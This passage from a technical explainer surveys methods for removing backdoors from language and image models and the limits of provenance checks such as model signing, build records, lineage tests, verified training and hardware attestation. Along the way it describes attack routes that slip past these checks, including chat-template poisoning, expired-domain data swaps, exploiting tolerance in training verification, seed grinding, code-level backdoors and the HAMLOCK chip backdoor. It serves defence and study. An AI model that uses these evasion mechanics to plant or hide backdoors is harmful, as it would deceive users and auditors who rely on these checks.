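The first part of a channel's score is high if new backdoors change the channel a lot, and the second part is high if they all change it in the same direction. The defender resets the 3% to 8% of MLP channels with the highest scores, then fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples.

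Li and Kim tested this on versions of Llama 2 with five types of backdoor. One set of backdoors changed the sentiment of the model's answers, and another made it refuse requests. The table gives the average attack success rate over the five types. A rival method, *CROW* (2024), fine-tunes a model so that its internal states change smoothly from layer to layer, on the theory that triggers cause abrupt changes.

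| Model and behaviour | No defence (%) | Clean fine-tuning (%) | Fine-pruning (%) | CROW (%) | Li and Kim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, sentiment | 28 | 29 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| 13 billion, sentiment | 52 | 52 | 18 | 24 | 3 |
| 7 billion, refusal | 82 | 83 | 46 | 51 | 7 |
| 13 billion, refusal | 88 | 88 | 62 | 68 | 26 |

The new method did best in every row, but the larger model still refused about a quarter of triggered requests. The loss in ordinary performance was modest. After treatment for one sentiment backdoor, the smaller model solved 17.6% of maths problems, compared with 13.6% before treatment and 23.0% for a model that had never been attacked.

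A further test casts some doubt on the vaccine analogy. When Li and Kim scored channels only by how much they changed, the method reduced a refusal backdoor's success rate to 10.3%, about the same as the 10.7% with the full score. Scoring only by agreement between the invented backdoors left it at 77%. So the shared direction, which is supposed to identify the mechanism common to all backdoors, contributed little to removal, though including it preserved slightly more accuracy. Using several invented backdoors did help, as the success rate was 41% with only one pair of copies.

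In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to respond properly to that trigger, hoping to disable the unknown backdoor too. This relies on the finding that backdoors for the same task cause similar changes inside the model, so a defender who guesses the attacker's task wrongly may remove only the planted backdoor.

The other two methods in Antipov's report suit different situations. One finds the directions in a LoRA adapter that carry the backdoor's influence and removes them. The other must be applied during training, so someone who receives a finished model cannot use it. A developer training on data that may be poisoned adds several extra modules, steers the malicious behaviour into one of them, and then switches that module off.

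*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) examines a technique similar to the first. The defender runs 12 clean instructions through the adapter, then runs them again with each of six short endings, and records how the adapter's output changes in each module. The main direction of change is then projected out. If it is the unit vector $v$, an output $y$ becomes

$$y' = y-(v\cdot y)\,v.$$

With $v=(0.6, 0.8)$, an output of $(3, 4)$ becomes zero, while $(4, -3)$ passes unchanged. The endings can be known triggers, guesses or harmless polite phrases. The less they resemble the real trigger, the less reason there is to expect them to give the right direction. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead realign a suspect adapter's directions with the base model, layer by layer. They report success against five attacks on three models, building each patch in less than 20 seconds. The method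 requires a trusted base model, so it doesn't address a backdoor in the base.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender already knows the trigger, so its results say little about blind removal.

Merging dilutes a backdoor by averaging the suspect model's weights with another model's. In the toy example, if the other model has zeros where the backdoor's weights are, averaging halves $a$, $u$ and $b$, so the sticker adds $5\times(0.5-0.25)=1.25$ instead of 5. *Lethe* trains a clean model on a small dataset and merges it with the suspect one. It also adds relevant, harmless text to prompts to draw attention away from the trigger. A team from the Korean university UNIST combined merging with quantization and a search for unusual weights to take second place in a 2026 contest for removing unknown backdoors, according to ZDNet Korea's *UNIST, 특정 단어에 돌변하는 AI 해결법으로 세계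 대회 2위*. For text-generation tasks, the team kept only what several models had in common, which could fail if the models share a backdoored ancestor.

The ProAttack researchers suggest using LoRA to fine-tune on untrusted data, because its small update has less capacity to learn a backdoor. Help Net Security reports that this substantially lowered attack success rates, as long as the rank stayed low. LoRA is not a general safeguard, because attackers can put working backdoors in LoRA adapters, and fine-tuning with LoRA tends to preserve any backdoor already in the base model.

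### Backdoors built to persist, and the meaning of zero

There is less evidence on backdoors designed to resist removal. One of the five types that Li and Kim tested is modelled on *Sleeper Agents*. Their method reduced the refusal rate for this type from 63% to 8% in the smaller model and from 83% to 27% in the larger. But these models had not learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, unlike some of the models whose backdoors survived adversarial training in the original experiment. Li and Kim also did not test attacks such as P-Trojan, in which the attacker chooses a trigger that clean training reinforces.

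For image classifiers, *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) states that no universal defence yet covers both ordinary backdoors and those that a later change to the model activates. It proposes widening the gap on clean inputs between the target class's score and the highest score among the other classes. Suppose "stop" normally leads "speed limit" by 3, and a trigger adds 5 to the score for "speed limit". The model then picks "speed limit". If training widens the lead to 8, the same trigger fails, though one with a larger effect could still succeed.

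A backdoor may remain even when a known trigger fails every time in a test. NIST's language-model round used 100 test prompts per model. If the trigger fails on all 100, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that encounters the trigger 32 times would have about a 62% chance of obeying it at least once, if the attempts are independent.

The model may also have a second backdoor with a different trigger, which the test would not detect. And the treatment may have suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. For example, MIMIC almost disabled the backdoors in image encoders, but they partly returned after more clean fine-tuning.

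Someone who tries to remove any backdoor from a downloaded model can measure how much accuracy the model lost on ordinary inputs, but cannot check whether the removal worked without knowing the trigger.

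## What provenance checks can and cannot establish

A user who cannot rule out a backdoor by scanning or treating a model can still check where the model came from. These checks range from confirming that a file is intact to proving that a particular training run produced the model. They all concern the model's history, not its behaviour, so a model can pass every one and still have a backdoor.

In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, distinguishes three kinds of claim. An integrity claim gives a model's fingerprint, a provenance claim names the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim gives some other fact about it, such as a test score. Each claim holds only "as attested by identity A", so the user must decide whether to trust A. If a developer signed the statement "this model has no backdoor", the signature would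 prove who made the statement but not whether it was true. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's robustness, which depends on the training process and the data.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing a single byte of the file changes the hash. Comparing a file with a stored hash shows whether the file has changed since the user recorded the hash. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) points out that a hash cannot show that the file was the right one to begin with. A backdoored model passes this check if the user copied the hash from the attacker's page.

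A digital signature ties the hash to an identity. The main standard for models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as joint work by Google, HiddenLayer, NVIDIA and others. The publisher's program hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs it. The user's program recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

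Publishers can sign with a long-lived private key, but anyone who steals the key can sign anything. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this by checking the signer's login with an identity provider and issuing a short-lived certificate. It also records each signature in a public log.

A valid signature proves that someone able to sign as the publisher signed exactly these files. The user still has to trust the publisher, everyone who can sign in its name, and the service that ties the signature to that name. If an employee alters the weights after training but before signing, the signature is still valid. CoSAI therefore recommends signing when training ends as well as at publication. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company signs just before publishing, so its signature can't reveal changes made earlier. Its catalogue includes a signed copy of Meta's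 Llama 3.1, which users verify with NVIDIA's certificate. This confirms which files NVIDIA released, but it provides no assurance from Meta about how the model was trained.

Some publishers sign only part of what they release. A language model usually comes with a chat template, a small piece of code that arranges the user's messages before the model reads them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through the template when the publisher has signed only the weights. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack, but the paper reports that publishers on open repositories rarely do this.

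Adoption of signing is uneven. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Hugging Face lets users sign their changes with a personal key (*Signing commits with GPG*). *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), with data up to 2023, found signatures on only 0.07% of the items it examined on Hugging Face, compared with 94% on Maven Central, a Java software repository that requires them. Signatures also have to be checked, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that organisations still have to arrange this by hand when they download models to serve to users.

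### PoisonGPT and the honest publisher

*S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), the record of an industry meeting, lists among its open questions how anyone can know that a copy of Llama on Hugging Face is really Llama. A signature could help in cases like PoisonGPT, an altered copy of GPT-J-6B that Huynh and Hardouin uploaded under the misspelled name EleuterAI. If EleutherAI, the real developer, had signed the original, the user's program would compute a different hash for the altered weights and find no valid EleutherAI signature for it.

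The user has to check the signature against the right name, however. In OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Google and Kaggle, a website for sharing models and data, tested a system that automatically signs each model with the uploader's account. OpenSSF says this ends the guessing about whether a model came from Meta or a spoofed account. But an account with the misspelled name EleuterAI would also get a valid signature under that name, and the page would mark the model as signed. The command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires users to supply the identity they expect, so the check will succeed if they copy that identity from the counterfeit page.

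An organisation can avoid this by keeping its own list of approved signers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* recommends checking both the signature and whether the signer is authorised. The organisation also has to reject unsigned models, or an attacker can leave the signature out. As long as most models on a repository are unsigned, this rule would exclude most of what people want to download.

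An honest, careful publisher can still release a backdoored model if it trains on web text into which an attacker has slipped a few hundred poisoned documents. If the publisher signs the model under its real name as soon as training ends, and nobody alters it afterward, a user who downloads it from the right account and checks for the right identity will see every check succeed, even though the signed weights contain the backdoor.

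A signature protects a model between the publisher and the user, which is where the PoisonGPT attacker acted, but the web attacker acted before the publisher had a model to sign. OpenSSF similarly notes that nothing in an open repository indicates that an uploaded model matches what its developers intended during training.

### Build records and bills of materials

A signed build record covers part of the earlier stretch. SLSA, a framework for securing software, defines such records, and developers often write them in the in-toto format. According to *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026), a SLSA record for ordinary software identifies the source code repository, the exact version of the code and the automated workflow that built the package. A model's record could list the training code, the settings, and the hashes of the dataset and the base model.

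A signed provenance record proves that a particular identity stated that a given process and inputs produced the model. Its value depends on who wrote it. A record from an independent build service is harder to falsify than one the developer typed in, but Nesbitt notes that an attacker who takes over the developer's workflow can use that workflow to publish a malicious release with a valid record. Linux distributions such as Debian rely less on the developer because they build packages on their own machines from the uploaded source. A model repository can't easily do the same, because it would have to repeat the training.

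Build records for models are at an earlier stage than signatures. In September 2025, CoSAI described support for signed provenance records as a goal for future releases of the OMS software.

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of a system's components. SC Media's opinion piece *Why AI software bills of materials are essential to AI trust* says it should include models, datasets, prompts, plugins, permissions and outside services. The inventory shows what its author declared, but the user has to trust that nothing was left out, and a declared dataset can still be poisoned.

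A provenance record can also miss changes to the data if it only hashes a list of web addresses. An attacker can take over an expired domain and replace the pictures there without changing the list's hash. Hashing the downloaded pictures would let someone who later downloaded different ones notice the change. But if the developer hashed the pictures after the attacker had replaced them, the hashes would match the poisoned pictures.

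### The compressed copy that people run

Many people run a quantized copy of a model, which has fewer digits per weight and is often made by a third party, instead of the files the developer signed. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for models in GGUF, a popular format for such copies. None recorded enough about the computing environment, in the file or its description, for an outsider to repeat the quantization and get exactly the same file.

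The environment matters because processors and compilers differ in when they round. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers for $1.23\times4.56-5.60$. The exact product is 5.6088. If the computer rounds this to 5.61 before subtracting, the answer is 0.0100. If it does both steps in one operation and rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.00880. The quantization program compares many such results to choose a scale for each small block of weights, so a tiny difference can change the scale it chooses and the numbers it stores.

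A few missing details can prevent someone from reproducing a model file. Liu and Tsai took two quantized files from each of four well-documented repositories and could reproduce one of the eight from the published information. When they added the rounding setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven on one type of processor and five on another. A compiler option that fixes the rounding removed most of the differences between machines, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they tested.

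An exact match proves that the quantized file was faithfully produced from the full-precision one, so the user doesn't have to trust whoever quantized it if someone independent has repeated the work. An approximate match is much weaker evidence. Liu and Tsai found that their statistical test could distinguish random tampering above a certain level from ordinary rounding differences, but it missed a targeted edit.

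Even an exact match does not rule out a backdoor in the full-precision model, including one that an attacker designed to stay dormant until quantization. Nobody tampered with the quantization in that case, so repeating it reproduces the backdoor.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

Provenance records can be missing or false. For example, a developer may copy someone else's model and claim to have trained it from scratch. A lineage test checks the models themselves for evidence of copying. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a free toolkit for such tests, released in April 2026. The toolkit first compares two models' designs. If that is inconclusive, it compares five features of their weights, chosen because fine-tuning tends not to change them.

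One provenance check compares the similarities among token embeddings in two models. Suppose a model represents "cat" as (1, 0), "dog" as (0.8, 0.6) and "car" as (0, 1). The cosine similarity is 0.8 between cat and dog, 0.6 between dog and car, and 0 between cat and car. Light fine-tuning might move "dog" to (0.79, 0.61), which changes its similarity to each of the other two by about 0.01. A model trained separately would probably have quite different similarities. Close agreement across tens of thousands of tokens is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

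The test supports the claim that two models share an origin without requiring the user to trust either developer. Its result still depends on the test's thresholds and on the user having a genuine copy of the suspected ancestor. According to Help Net Security, the toolkit classifies models with identical design specifications as related without checking their weights. This could produce false matches, because independent developers can train models to the same specification.

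PoisonGPT would pass a lineage test. The toolkit would presumably report, correctly, that the model descends from GPT-J-6B. A test that ignores the changes made by fine-tuning will also tend to miss the small changes an attacker makes. A backdoor in the common ancestor would not change the result either.

### Re-running the training

A stronger check is to verify the training itself. In a "proof of learning", the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used in each interval. A verifier loads one saved copy, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the saved one. "Proof of training data" uses the same kind of record to establish which data produced the model, and must also rule out training on undeclared data.

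If the verifier repeats every segment and gets exact matches, this proves that the recorded code, data and starting point produce these weights, even if the trainer is dishonest. But a complete check takes about as much compute as the original training, and a user with that much compute could train their own model. An auditor could do the check once on behalf of all users, or check only a sample of the segments.

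Sampling works badly against a small change. Suppose the record has 10,000 segments and 100 are false. Checking 300 at random will include at least one false segment with probability

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95.$$

If only one segment is false, the verifier has to check 9,500 for the same chance of catching it. Liu and Tsai derive the same relationship for spot checks on parts of a quantized file: the number of checks must grow in proportion to $N/m$ when $m$ of $N$ parts are altered. A backdoor may need only one false segment, because methods such as BadEdit write it directly into a few weights, and an attacker can do this between two saved copies. Checking the segments with the largest changes first might not help, because the edit can be small.

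Exact matching is also difficult. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. In the 32-bit format common in machine learning, $(10^8+1)-10^8$ gives 0, because the format cannot represent $10^8+1$ and rounds it to $10^8$. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of units, and the order in which these finish can vary from run to run, so the result can vary too.

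Liu and Tsai did not exactly reproduce the results of a calculation much simpler than training. Some quantized files depend on statistics that a publisher collects by running the model over a text. Liu and Tsai recomputed these statistics with the same model, text and software version, and none of the 186 sets matched the published ones exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but using the recomputed statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. Differences can grow during training because each step builds on the result of the previous one. A discrepancy of one part in ten million that grew by 1% per step would reach 0.2% after 1,000 steps.

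A verifier can allow for rounding errors by accepting small deviations, but a dishonest trainer can exploit this tolerance. Suppose the verifier permits a deviation of $\varepsilon$ per segment. Over 1,000 segments, honest rounding errors point in random directions and mostly cancel, adding up to roughly $\sqrt{1000}\,\varepsilon\approx32\varepsilon$. A trainer who pushes the weights in the same direction each time can move them by $1{,}000\,\varepsilon$, if later training does not pull them back. Every segment passes because the verifier starts each one from the trainer's own saved copy of the weights. A forger can also start from doctored weights and work backwards, searching for a series of earlier copies whose steps all fall within the tolerance.

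If every machine did its arithmetic in a fixed order, no tolerance would be needed, but the computation would usually be slower. The compiler option that Liu and Tsai tested does this for one source of variation in quantization, which is a much smaller task than making a large training run repeatable.

Even a perfect re-run of training does not reveal a backdoor planted through poisoned web data. The poisoned documents are in the recorded dataset, so the verifier trains on them too and obtains the same backdoor.

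### Mathematical proofs and attested chips

A zero-knowledge proof would let a trainer show that the training was done correctly without revealing the data or the weights. The trainer first publishes a commitment to the data, which works like a hash and stops the trainer from swapping the data later. The trainer then produces a proof that running the stated program on the committed data gives the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof, usually with far less computation than the training took.

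Checking can be cheaper than computing because a random test exposes errors. Suppose someone claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&23\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

One way to test this is to multiply both sides by a random vector, say (1, 1). On the left, the second matrix turns it into (11, 15), and the first turns that into (41, 93). On the right, the claimed product gives (42, 93), so the claim is false (the 23 should be 22). For large matrices, this test takes much less work than multiplying them, and repeating it with new random vectors makes an undetected error very unlikely. Proof systems for large computations build on similar tests and add cryptography to hide the numbers.

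The user has to trust the cryptographic assumptions and the description of the training program, but not the trainer or the trainer's machines. Non-determinism is also less of a problem, since the proof can specify exact whole-number arithmetic, though the trainer then has to use that arithmetic in training. The obstacle is the amount of computation the trainer needs to produce the proof, which has to cover every operation. If producing the proof took 1,000 times as long as the training, a one-week run would need about 19 years on the same machines. Proving only the last stage of fine-tuning would take less computation but would establish nothing about the base model.

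If the trainer keeps the committed dataset secret, a proof can still establish that it was used in training, but outsiders cannot search it for poison.

Attested hardware requires less computation, because the chip does the ordinary computation and adds a signed statement. Liu and Tsai describe a trusted execution environment as hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. For training, this would prove that a chip with a genuine manufacturer's key signed a statement that this code ran on this data. The user has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, the protection of the key, and everything in the machine that the statement doesn't cover. Someone who extracts the key can sign false statements. In 2025, CoSAI listed signing for this kind of hardware under future research and development.

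Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs work best against a trainer who lies about how a model was trained. If an honest trainer unknowingly uses poisoned web data, the attestation will be accurate even though the model has a backdoor.

### Who chose the random numbers

A training run uses random numbers to set the starting weights, the order of the data and other details. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some networks, an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor by tampering with these numbers alone. If the training record simply lists the numbers as an input, a verifier who repeats the run will get the same backdoored weights and correctly conclude that the record is accurate.

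Requiring the trainer to generate the random numbers from a short seed with a standard algorithm limits an attacker considerably. The attacker can no longer insert numbers with a hidden pattern and can only try different seeds. By trying a million seeds, the attacker can get a property that appears by chance in about one run in a million. Goldwasser and colleagues' construction needs thousands of numbers to follow a hidden pattern at once, which would happen by chance far less often.

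Publicly fixed randomness removes the trainer's remaining choice, which is the seed. The trainer first publishes commitments to the data, code and settings. A source that nobody controls, such as a public lottery draw, then supplies the seed. The commitments must come first because a trainer who already knew the seed could adjust the data to suit it. The trainer could still abandon a run with an unhelpful seed and commit to a slightly different run, so a public log should list every commitment, including those for abandoned runs. A proof or a re-run must then show that the trainer used the seed. These steps cannot rule out that the data was poisoned before the trainer committed to it.

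### Backdoors outside the weights

An architecture backdoor is in the program that defines the network. Consider a network whose code computes

$$f(x)+c\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(t(x)-\tau\big),$$

where $f$ is the ordinary network, $t(x)$ measures how strongly a checkerboard pattern appears in the picture, and $c$ and $\tau$ are constants written into the code. Gradient descent updates only the weights in $f$. A user could erase all of them, train again from random values on trusted data, and still have the backdoor. The proof of that training would be valid, because the trainer really did train the network that the code describes.

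Signing the code along with the weights prevents an outsider from adding a backdoor to the code after release. If the publisher added the backdoor, or copied it from a tainted library, the signature covers it too. To find it, the user has to read the code or compare it with a trusted design. This is more practical than inspecting weights, since the code that defines a network may be only a few hundred lines long.

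*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor split between a model and the chip that runs it. In its scenario, a company sends its model to an outside manufacturer to run on a custom chip, as makers of cars and small devices often do. The attacker changes up to three neurons so that they produce unusually large values when a trigger appears. The model alone still gives the right answer. On the chip, one hidden circuit monitors those neurons, and when it detects the large values, a second circuit raises the score of the attacker's class.

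The first circuit can be tiny because of how computers store numbers. A 32-bit number has an 8-bit exponent, which records its approximate size as a power of two. The stored exponent is 128 for 3.5 and 131 for 20. If clean pictures keep a neuron below 8, the circuit only needs to check whether the exponent is at least 130.

Amgain and colleagues tested the attack on four image datasets. Without the malicious chip, at most 0.6% of triggered images were classified as the attacker's chosen class. With it, the one-neuron version succeeded every time and the three-neuron version 93% to 100% of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 3 points. Fine-tuning and pruning left the one-neuron version fully effective and the three-neuron version successful at least about 90% of the time. Based on a circuit design rather than a manufactured chip, they estimated that the circuits would add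 at most about 0.1% to the chip's area.

Neural Cleanse and MNTD, two detectors of backdoored models, found nothing in the HAMLOCK models. This is weak evidence that HAMLOCK is especially stealthy, because they also missed every model with DFBA, the ordinary backdoor that Amgain and colleagues used for comparison. Two methods that look for triggered inputs in a network's internal activity give stronger evidence. They separated DFBA's triggered pictures from clean ones well, but did no better than chance on HAMLOCK's. However, the detectors examined the model without the chip, where triggered pictures cause no errors, so there was no misbehaviour to find.

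In one version of the attack, the company trains a clean model itself and the manufacturer alters it afterwards. The company knows the model's complete training history, and a signature on the weights would expose the change if someone could read the weights back from the finished chip, but Amgain and colleagues consider reading them back practically impossible. The attack requires control over the design or manufacture of a custom chip, and their study doesn't cover ordinary processors or graphics cards.

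Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, suggests inspecting the manufactured silicon and monitoring the model in operation, according to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*. A company could also replay some of the device's real inputs on a trusted computer and compare the outputs. It would not need to know the trigger, but if it replayed 1% of inputs, it would have only a 1% chance of catching an attack that happens once.

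### Attack routes and checks

The table compares four checks across the main routes. "Verified training" means a full re-run, a mathematical proof or an attested run, in each case with a tested and published network design.

| Attack route | Publisher's signature | Signed build record | Lineage test | Verified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered model under a near-identical name (PoisonGPT) | Exposes it if the user requires the real publisher's identity | Same condition | Passes | Exposes a direct edit to the weights |
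| Repository or mirror changes the file | Exposes it | Exposes it | A small change passes | Exposes it |
| Thief signs with the publisher's identity | Passes | Exposes it only if the thief lacks control of the build | A small change passes | Exposes a direct edit |
| Publisher edits the weights after training | Passes | Passes if the publisher writes the record | Passes | Exposes it |
| Honest publisher trains on poisoned web data | Passes | Passes, but names the data | Passes | Passes |
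| Trainer tampers with the random numbers | Passes | Passes | Passes | Exposes it only if the numbers come from a public source |
| Third party tampers while quantizing | Exposes nothing if only the original is signed | Exposes it if someone repeats the quantization exactly | A small change passes | Passes, as it covers only the original |
| Publisher hides a backdoor in the network's code | Passes | Passes unless someone reviews the code | Passes | Exposes it only through the comparison with the published design |
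| Manufacturer hides half the backdoor in a chip (HAMLOCK) | Passes unless someone can read the weights back | Passes | Passes | Passes |

### What provenance does achieve

Signatures reduce the number of people who could have planted a backdoor. Without them, the attacker could be anyone who can impersonate an account, break into a repository or alter a download in transit. If the user checks that the signature is from the right publisher, an attacker has to get into the publisher's own systems, influence its training data or be the publisher. Verified training narrows the group further, to people who can affect the data, the code or the hardware.

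Signatures also make publishers answerable for what they release. CoSAI expects users to stop trusting an identity that has made a false claim. This threat deters a company that depends on its reputation more than the owner of a new account, who can discard it and open another. Publishers can also detect impostors by checking a public log for signatures they did not make. Accountability works slowly against backdoors, though, because nobody can be blamed for a backdoor until someone discovers it.

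If researchers learn that a widely used dataset was poisoned, provenance records can help people find the affected models. Build records would identify the base models trained on the dataset, and signed links between each model and its parent would lead to the fine-tuned and quantized versions. Nesbitt describes a tool called GUAC that combines such records into a searchable map for this purpose. But if only 80% of models name their parent correctly, only about half of the models three steps from the base can be traced back to it ($0.8^3\approx0.51$). Lineage tests could fill some of these gaps by comparing an undocumented model with the affected base.

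Tracing a model to a poisoned base model doesn't establish that the backdoor is still there, since later training may have removed it. But once researchers have found the backdoor's trigger, the owner knows to test for it.

Finally, provenance checks help with detection and removal methods that compare a suspect model with its base, because the checks can verify that the base is the true parent. The user also has to know that the base is clean, which provenance cannot establish.
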